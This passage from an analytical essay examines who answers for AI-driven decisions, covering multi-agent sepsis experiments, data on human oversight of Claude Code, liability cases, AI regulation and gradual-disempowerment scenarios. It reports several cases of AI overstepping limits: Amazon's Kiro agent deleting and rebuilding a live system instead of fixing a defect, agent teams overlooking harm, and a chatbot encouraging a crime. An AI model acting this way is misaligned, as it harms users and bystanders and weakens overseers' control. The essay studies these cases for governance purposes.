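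No one could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even with no false alarms, catching 27 of them would cost 27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to define part of the goal themselves by deciding how many missed cases a saving was worth.

Teams and single agents decided differently. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five models. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its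 copies will behave. Training also can't fully explain these differences, because the trade-off changed with how people had organised the work while the model and its goals stayed the same.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. In a team, each agent tended to stay within its own part of the job. Teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agents' advantage across all five models fell from 24 points to 4.

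That is good evidence for their explanation, but the transcripts were judged by another Claude model, which had access to each run's outcome. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task. All the models also came from one developer.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only sometimes. In the sepsis task, the best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software, and having the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements first. Together these raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. The lead alone raised it by 26 points and the document alone by 15. The document did not make agents test more, so it probably worked by making them more cautious. Naumov and Tao reached a similar conclusion about giving one participant the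 final say, although they modelled blame, while Srinivasan and colleagues measured behaviour.

A hospital with urgent uses for the money might reasonably prefer the team's cheaper software even if it catches less sepsis, but somebody at the hospital should make that choice. A deployer that splits a budget among nine agents and puts none of them in charge of safety may change what the system aims for, even if its written goals stay the same.

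### What users hand over

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much authority people give agents in their own work, which trials like these cannot show. It draws on millions of interactions, many with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions. After 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

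Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users still left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted, and the figures don't measure how closely they were watching. The turns were also far shorter than five years of budget decisions. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest one in a thousand lasted about 45 minutes in January 2026.

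Users mostly kept control of the goal. When Claude Code stopped to consult them, it was most often to offer a choice of approaches (35 per cent of stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and only 5 per cent of interruptions changed what they were asking for.

Later figures suggest that human approval is often a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a particular action, but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and inserted a plainly dangerous command into their work, which they caught 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the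 same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product with the automated check. Even so, a health authority would probably learn more from asking its manager to review the plan behind 300 budget changes than from asking the manager to approve each change separately.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. This may well prevent harm, but the developer, through its software, now decides which actions are too risky to run, instead of the user. If the check misses a risky action, the user may never have seen it, and the developer may have known little about what it would affect.

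People sometimes hand over value judgements as well as tasks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Roughly one conversation in 2,100 carried a severe risk that the system would distort the user's value judgements, and severe problems were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. These were individuals asking about their own lives, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a board would let a system choose its aims.

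None of these records shows an institution handing over its goals. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers' agents. About 73 per cent of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But Anthropic examined the actions one at a time and could see little of the organisations behind them. If a health authority were operating at level C, its agents' actions could appear in the data as ordinary database queries. The AI Village comes closest to level C, since its agents chose what to work on for a week, but no institution had to bear the consequences of their choices.

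### After the agent has acted

When an agent works unsupervised, people need other ways to stop it, check its work and undo its mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for these in 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers along with some technical guides and governance frameworks. They counted how many clearly described each feature:

| Feature | Documents that clearly described it |
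|---|---|
| The tools an agent can use | 40 |
| A record of what it did | 37 |
| A check before an action with serious consequences | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not a working agent. The counts cover only public information, and developers may have controls that they don't publish. One person did most of the classification, and many of the papers were written for other purposes, but the difference between 37 and 1 is too large for a few disputed classifications to explain.

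Good records help an official explain a decision, which is one of the conditions of governance. They are much less help to people who want to contest or reverse it. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person who gives an agent permission and the person who needs a remedy may be different people. An airline's agent can follow company policy exactly and still leave a passenger with no way to object. The dialysis patients never instructed the health authority's system and would not have access to its records. If the authority bought an agent like those in most of these documents, it could probably show an inquiry each step that led to the closure, but it would still have to create a way for patients to appeal.

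## Court rulings, statutes and public inquiries

Patients who cannot appeal a decision within a health authority can still sue. The court must then either hold someone liable or award the claimants nothing. Public inquiries usually award no compensation, but they can make officials explain their actions.

### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known case of a company denying responsibility for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but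 the airline refused.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" was Rivers's summary of what the argument implied, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline, as *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) does. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care over its accuracy, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

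Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked or why it gave the wrong answer. Rivers did not need to know, because the airline was responsible for whatever its website told people. The case was also easier to decide because the airline already had a policy, which the chatbot had misstated. At level C, there would be no such policy to compare with the aim the system chose. A small-claims ruling also does not bind other courts.

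An Australian court reached nearly the opposite result on similar facts. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum by a deadline. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to waive it, because a decision requires a mental process and no official had considered the question. Some Australian statutes avoid this result by treating a computer's decision as the official's own, which seems wise, since otherwise a public body could escape an apparent promise because no official had considered it.

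### A driver, a carmaker and a jury

In the case of Naibel Benavides Leon, jurors divided fault between a human supervisor and the company that built the system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Benavides, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

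Tesla blamed McGee alone. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. She reasoned that careless driving did not automatically make McGee solely responsible, particularly as he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla.

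Tesla was assigned a third of the fault but owes $243 million, nearly twice the whole compensation award. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that jurors set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Tesla owes a third of the compensation, about $43 million, and all of the punitive damages. McGee's share of the compensation would be about $86 million, but he will not pay it because he had settled separately with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

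Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

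The dispute is about how far a manufacturer must plan for a driver who stops supervising the car. The plaintiffs said the car should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside its lane. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla reply that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. They also argue that braking for more hazards would cause some collisions by stopping cars for no reason. They fear that companies will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more.

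Their point about the accelerator is strong. But two of the three alleged defects concern how people were meant to supervise the system, not how well it drove. If the verdict stands, a developer that sells a system on the understanding that a person will watch it may be liable for making it too easy for that person not to watch. That would matter to the health authority's manager, whose workload depends on how the board and the developer chose to set up reviewing.

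The plaintiffs also struggled to get an explanation of the crash. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Few bereaved families could pay a researcher to recover such data.

### The moral crumple zone

Tesla's defence would have made McGee what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly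 by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice in doing because of automation. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. American accident investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. They also found that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and supervised its operators poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

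Vasquez and McGee were both at fault, but an operator at fault can still fit Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, which requires only that they take blame out of proportion to their control. How much control an operator had is often disputable. Both drivers, for example, could have looked up and braked. But experiments on how people check automated systems suggest that their attention lapses predictably when the system is usually right, so a company that relies on human attention has chosen a weak safeguard.

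Medsker and Virmani argue that companies can gain from this weakness, because a required human review gives them a legal defence and somebody to blame. Their example is Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon assigned to fix a defect in a billing tool in December 2025. The agent instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani overstate their case when they say no human could have prevented the failure, since someone could have narrowed the permissions. But Amazon's rule that two people approve such changes applied to human engineers and not to the agent, and the engineer may not have written that rule.

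Like Buddeberg, they want reviewers to have enough information and time. They add that reviewers should know whether an action is reversible, and that the software itself should enforce a refusal. Of these, the health authority's manager has at most the power to refuse. If the dialysis unit's closure went to trial, the authority's lawyers could show the court the manager's signature, which the manager would have trouble explaining.

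The jury in the Benavides case did not place all the blame on the driver, perhaps partly because the victim was a bystander. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. In most American states, a driver found 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing from Tesla, even if the jury agreed that the system was defective.

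### Robodebt

Even basic software can raise these questions of responsibility. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Ministers and officials set the goal of saving more than a billion dollars, and software did simple arithmetic to achieve it.

The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits. Averaging their annual total of A$26,000 gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they appeared to have hidden A$13,000. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but under the scheme recipients had to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with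 payslips from years earlier. By the time the scheme ended, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.8 billion from more than 400,000 people.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and that the proposal put to Cabinet the next year did not mention the problem. Holmes called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding, saying he had relied on his department's advice. Officials described pressure to deliver savings, and some said they had assumed others had settled the legal question.

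The government settled a class action in 2020 without admitting liability, agreeing to refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers bore the cost of both agreements. In 2024 the public service's disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

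Robodebt shows that not every failure of answerability can be blamed on AI. The goal was explicit and the calculation was simple, yet responsibility was still scattered among ministers, two departments and their lawyers. Even so, Holmes could reconstruct how the goal had taken priority over the law, because people had written emails, drafts and legal advice, and she could summon them to explain what they had written. An inquiry into the dialysis unit at level C would find much less evidence of this kind. The system might have left excellent records of which programmes it compared, and the board members could testify about why they had bought it, but no witness could say why they had put years of healthy life first.

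### Paying for what someone else did

Vicarious liability is one of two old legal ways to make a party pay without proving that it was careless. Under it, a delivery company pays when its driver negligently hits a cyclist, even if the company trained the driver perfectly. The reasons are that the company benefits from the work, can insure against the risk, and usually has more money than the driver.

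Employers' vicarious liability for their employees is hard to extend to AI systems, because it normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and only a legal person can commit one. Agency law has the same difficulty. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the standard American definition, in which one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control. An AI agent is not a person in that sense. Courts can get round this by treating the software as part of the company's own conduct, as Rivers did, or legislators can apply the existing rules by analogy.

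Kolt uses agency law to examine how people can control AI agents, as well as who pays when they cause harm. Human agents owe duties of loyalty and must stay within their authority, and principals control them through incentives, monitoring and penalties. He doubts that these tools will work well on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves unclear whether the agent may use any platform, when it must report back, and whether it may hire other agents.

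The other, strict liability, doesn't require even the employee to have done wrong. The defendant pays because its activity or product caused the harm, just as a tiger's keeper pays for injuries the animal causes even if the fence was excellent. Lawmakers use strict liability for defective products and unusually dangerous activities. It gives developers a reason to look for problems nobody has yet proved they should know about, but it can also discourage useful products.

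Criminal law is harder to adapt because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an AI agent that goes beyond its user's lawful instructions and hires people online to do separate parts of a crime. The user did not intend the crime, the workers do not know they are part of one, and the agent has no mind that the law recognises. Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers when the risk is common knowledge, and offences for users who deliberately bypass a system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. Punishing users without proof of intent would be harsh if "common knowledge" came to include everything AI agents have ever done wrong.

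Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot companion had encouraged him. The judge accepted that the encouragement contributed to the crime. A friend who said the same things could have faced prosecution as an accessory. The judge reached no conclusion about the chatbot's culpability and did not focus on its developer's liability, so only Chail was held responsible.

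### The law in December 2026

California has legislated against the argument Rivers found remarkable. Under Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Baker Botts, a law firm, describes it as narrow but targeted.

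AB 316 is narrow because defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. California already made people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and plaintiffs must still prove such a claim under AB 316. A developer cannot argue that the system acted on its own, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. In many cases these would be the same argument in different words, and the second is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. California's courts will have to distinguish the barred argument from the permitted one.

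The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight in advance. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Assigning it to the health authority's overloaded manager would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

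These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Transparency duties generally began in August 2026 as planned.

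Compensation in Europe falls under a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court may consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Claimants can ask a court to order the disclosure of evidence. The court must presume a defect if the defendant does not comply, and it can also presume one if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Moffatt could not have used the directive, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not an overpriced ticket. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based liability for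 AI, which would have helped claimants in other cases.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what agents can do and access, and to make named people meaningfully accountable for them. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and warns that people can start giving approval automatically. The framework fits AI agents better than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, whose drafters mostly had single-purpose systems in mind. It is voluntary, so a family suing over a death could cite it only as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done.

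None of these four texts requires anyone to justify the goal of a system. AB 316 removes a defense, the directive concerns safety, and Article 14 and the Singapore framework mostly concern supervising a system whose purpose someone has already chosen.

### Making the system a legal person

A company can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits even though it is not a human being. Some lawyers have asked whether an AI system could do the same since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Such a system would need its own money or insurance to pay victims, who could claim against it without first working out which of its makers was at fault.

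More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the European Commission did not adopt the idea. One worry is that a system has only the money someone gives it, so a developer could put its riskiest product into an electronic person with a small fund. Victims would get nothing once the fund ran out. Companies already abuse limited liability this way, but courts can sometimes hold the owners of a sham company liable, and directors have their own legal duties. Krook finds the idea of holding AI agents responsible for crimes unsatisfying on grounds of practicality and feasibility. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against recognising AI systems as persons.

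Legal personhood is easiest to justify where nobody is left to sue, which is not true in the dialysis case. Making the health authority's planner a legal person with 5 million of insurance would add another payer, but the board could then tell the families that the responsible party had already compensated them.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania appeared to go further and put an AI system in office. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a digital assistant with the face and voice of an actress, as the minister who would take charge of public procurement and rid it of corruption. The announcement prompted Livermore's worries about officials who never object.

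Diella, Albania's virtual minister, had less legal authority than its title suggested. The presidential decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for its creation and operation. Under Albania's constitution, ministers are assumed to be people, and opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. If a losing bidder challenged a contract, the responsible party would still be a human official or a public body.

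Diella's record was also modest. Before its promotion, it helped people use the government's online portal and helped issue about 36,600 documents. Reports from its first months in office describe a speech to parliament and plans for a gradual move into procurement, but no contract that it awarded. Rama then announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. They would take notes and suggest replies in debates, which is useful clerical work but doesn't involve exercising public power.

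Diella is therefore poor evidence that a state has handed real authority to AI, and better evidence that a title can mislead the public about who decides. In December 2025 the director and her deputy at the agency that had developed Diella were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging. Whatever the outcome of that case, staff at such an agency would be well placed to influence a procurement system by writing its instructions or choosing its data. Citizens who believed an incorruptible machine was in charge might not think to ask about those staff.

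### The dialysis unit in court

No country has all of these rules, but each can be applied to the closure of the dialysis unit at level C. The health authority could not defend itself by saying that the system had decided. Under Rivers's reasoning, the system would be part of the authority's own conduct, and AB 316 would bar the defence outright. The developer could not use that defence either. But each could still argue that the other, or the manager who signed, was at fault.

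The families' negligence claim would face an older obstacle. Common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for a public body's policy choices, because judges should not rewrite budgets. In *Nelson (City) v. Marchi* (2021), a woman sued a city after injuring her leg crossing a snowbank left by its ploughs. The Supreme Court of Canada held that whether a decision is "core policy", and therefore immune, depends on how senior the decision-makers were, whether they deliberated, how much the decision concerned budgets, and whether it rested on value judgements. The city's snow-clearing did not qualify, so the city was not immune.

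At level A, a board vote to close the unit would probably qualify for protection, so the families might get nothing even though every board member could explain the vote. At level C, no senior official deliberated about the unit or the aim, so the authority might lose its protection. The families could then recover more money than at level A, while learning less about why the unit closed. The authority's lawyers would reply that buying the system was itself a policy decision, and a court might accept that argument. If the court rejected it, boards would at least have a reason to deliberate themselves.

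The families could try a product liability claim against the developer. Under the European directive, death counts as damage and software as a product. A defect would be harder to prove, because the planner did not malfunction. It found an aim and pursued it competently. To call it unsafe, a court would need some idea of what aim a safe health planner would have chosen, or at least a minimum that every such planner should respect, such as not leaving dialysis patients without treatment they can reach. The minimum is much easier to defend, and a judge could apply it without deciding how to rank old patients against young ones.

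The AI Act would probably be of limited help. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether individuals qualify for essential services, including healthcare. The planner assesses programmes rather than individuals, so it may fall outside the list. A tool used to decide whether a patient receives dialysis would probably be high-risk, but a planner used to decide whether the dialysis unit closes might not be. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, also concerns decisions about a particular person.

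Suppose the families win anyway, and the court finds that the closure caused five of the nine deaths and awards 300,000 for each. The authority pays 1.5 million, which is less than the 2 million it saves a year by keeping the unit closed. It could instead settle for the same sum and, like the Australian government, admit nothing. Either way, the authority pays, but nobody has to argue in court that years of healthy life should come before fairness to remote districts, because that was never an element of the claim.

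Judicial review comes closer. The families would ask a judge to cancel the decision instead of awarding damages. Under a long-standing rule of administrative law, a body given a discretion by the legislature must exercise it itself, unless the statute allows it to delegate. If the statute required the board to set the region's health aims, a judge could find that the board had unlawfully given that task away, and send it back. The judge might also find that the authority should have consulted the patients. But such claims must often be brought within months, and the system chose its aim years before the closure. The judge would not decide whether the aim was good, so even a successful claim would only oblige the board to choose an aim lawfully, which it could do by adopting the system's aim after a short debate.

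### The harms that reach a courtroom

Court cases are an unrepresentative sample of delegation, because people sue over harm they can see and attribute. Medsker and Virmani observe that the successful claim in Moffatt involved a distinct loss, an identifiable victim, a simple chain of causes and a tribunal able to hear it. Benavides's family likewise sued over a single crash, and they had recorded data from the vehicle and a wealthy defendant.

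Settlements keep many of the remaining cases out of public view. In September 2026 Tesla settled a claim over a Model S that had hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that the deal avoided a jury trial. The judge had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The family may have received a fair sum, but Tesla's engineers will not answer questions about the crash in public.

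A system that chooses aims does much of its harm to people who never find out. Suppose the planner had kept the dialysis unit open and cancelled the blood pressure programme, and eight more people a year had died of strokes and heart attacks. Strokes happen in every region, so none of the eight families could show that theirs was one of the extra deaths, and probably none would suspect it. No one would sue, although more people would have died than in the case that did reach court. A board that learned about its system mainly from lawsuits would hear about the 40 dialysis patients but not about these deaths. For the same reason, the absence of rulings on AI systems that set institutional goals is weak evidence that they have done no harm.

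## Historical comparison and long-run scenarios of institutional control

No institution has let an AI system choose its goals for ten years, so nobody has seen what level C does to a health authority over time. But institutions have handed decisions to rulebooks, contractors and machines for more than a century, and some have tried to take those decisions back. Researchers have also built models and scenarios of what might happen if many institutions delegated to AI at once. The models and scenarios fit AI more closely than the history does, but they depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

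### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the investment bank analyst Dan Davies describes how large organisations come to make decisions that nobody can change. He calls this an accountability sink. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel company whose executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest later finds that their room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a clean room, and the guest cannot reach the executive. According to Davies, an accountability sink has to prevent the people affected by a decision from influencing how the organisation runs.

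The guest has someone to ask, which meets the first of the five conditions of governance. But the clerk knows little about the decision and can't change it. As Tim Harford points out in *Accountability Sinks*, nobody can hold people accountable for decisions they cannot change. The first condition is the easiest to maintain. A health authority could employ a complaints officer for decades after everyone had lost the ability to change anything.

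Managers create some accountability sinks to protect themselves, but Davies argues in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that others result from making decisions on a large scale. His example comes from a book by Bovens and Paul 't Hart. An investigator could attribute the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a contractor that ignored warnings about rubber seals, to poor communication between the contractor and NASA, to NASA's policy of launching unless someone identified a specific danger, or to budget pressure on NASA. All four explanations can be true, and which one investigators choose may depend on whom they want to blame.

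Accountability sinks can be useful. A commenter on the forum post *accountability sinks* compares them to insurance, because people who are safe from ruin are more willing to make decisions. But a motor insurer still records every crash and raises the premiums of bad drivers, so it protects drivers without breaking the link that Davies describes. A health authority could likewise protect its staff from punishment while acting on complaints.

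When a procedure also picks the aim, complaints can reach the decision-maker and still make no difference. Enough angry guests would eventually matter to the hotel executive, who wanted better accounts. At level C, the system might read every letter from the dialysis families and weigh each one by its effect on years of healthy life, so nine deaths among old and very ill patients would barely affect its decision. In an ordinary sink, a reformer can also look for whoever wrote the rule and argue with them about its purpose, but at level C no official chose the purpose.

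### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from single organisations to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation.
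3. If AI systems replace people's work and thinking, institutions will need people less, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems spread between institutions, as when companies use their profits to influence the law.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

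Institutions that use AI systems could drift away from what people want even if every system carries out its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may live comfortably but have less and less say, while in the absolute kind they struggle to meet basic needs. A region that spent ten years at level C could suffer relative disempowerment even if its health services improved. Attempts to help might also shift the problem elsewhere, as when a government gains power over people who have lost their wages by distributing AI profits to them.

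The third step matters most to the argument, and the main historical evidence for it comes from oil states. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar behaviour from a state funded by taxes on AI profits. However, researchers disagree about the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no sign that oil made them less democratic in the long run. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears after the 1970s, when governments took over most of the oil money from foreign companies.

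The history of dialysis also counts against the third step. In 1971 a kidney patient, Shep Glazer, underwent dialysis in front of a committee of the US Congress. The next year Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to almost everyone with kidney failure. These patients had little labour or tax revenue to offer and won by gaining the sympathy of voters and politicians, which shows that a group can have influence without being economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the sympathisers still mattered to the state, and there has never been a society in which almost nobody's work was needed.

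Gradual disempowerment is a conjecture supported by examples but not by a formal model. It assumes that AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly all work, that institutions that hold back will lose out to competitors, and that people will fail to organise against the change.

### Policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more specific route to the same result. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, hidden problems. Sahoo imagines a future in which very capable AI systems direct public money to whatever attracts attention. Emergencies absorb the budget, and experts in long-term planning leave. The remaining officials can no longer challenge the AI systems, so the values people first gave them stay in place even after the public's values have changed.

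Sahoo models part of this story. Each year, people's capacity to question the AI's recommendations shrinks by 8 per cent times the share of decisions they delegate, and by another 9 per cent if they leave that capacity unused. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would lose 17 per cent a year and have about 6 per cent of its capacity left after 15 years. In Sahoo's main simulation, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Under other assumptions, this takes 8 to 50 years. Ordinary safeguards only delay the result in the model.

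The equation makes this ending almost inevitable because capacity can shrink or stay the same but never grow, so hiring and training planners has no effect. If training instead restored 5 per cent of the missing capacity each year, capacity in an institution that delegated half its decisions and kept using its judgement would settle at about 56 per cent rather than approach zero.

Sahoo's historical check is also unreliable. Sahoo puts American federal spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and describes this as about 86 per cent of all federal spending. The government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the share would have been around 5 per cent.

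The health authority's system also did the opposite of what Sahoo predicts. It closed a highly visible unit to pay for blood pressure treatment, which prevents deaths that nobody can identify. A system would favour visible crises only if its aim or its data led it to. Sahoo's account is a conjecture about politics, and the equation adds little support.

### When moral AI undermines its own demand

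A board might try to stay safe by buying only AI systems that refuse to do certain kinds of harm. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) ask whether people would keep choosing such systems. In their model, strangers meet in pairs for a single deal, and each uses an AI agent. In their illustrative numbers, each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

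Some people in the model are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but cooperate only if they expect the other side to. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is. Each person picks either a "moral" AI, which cannot cheat, or an unconstrained one, and can see which one the other person picked.

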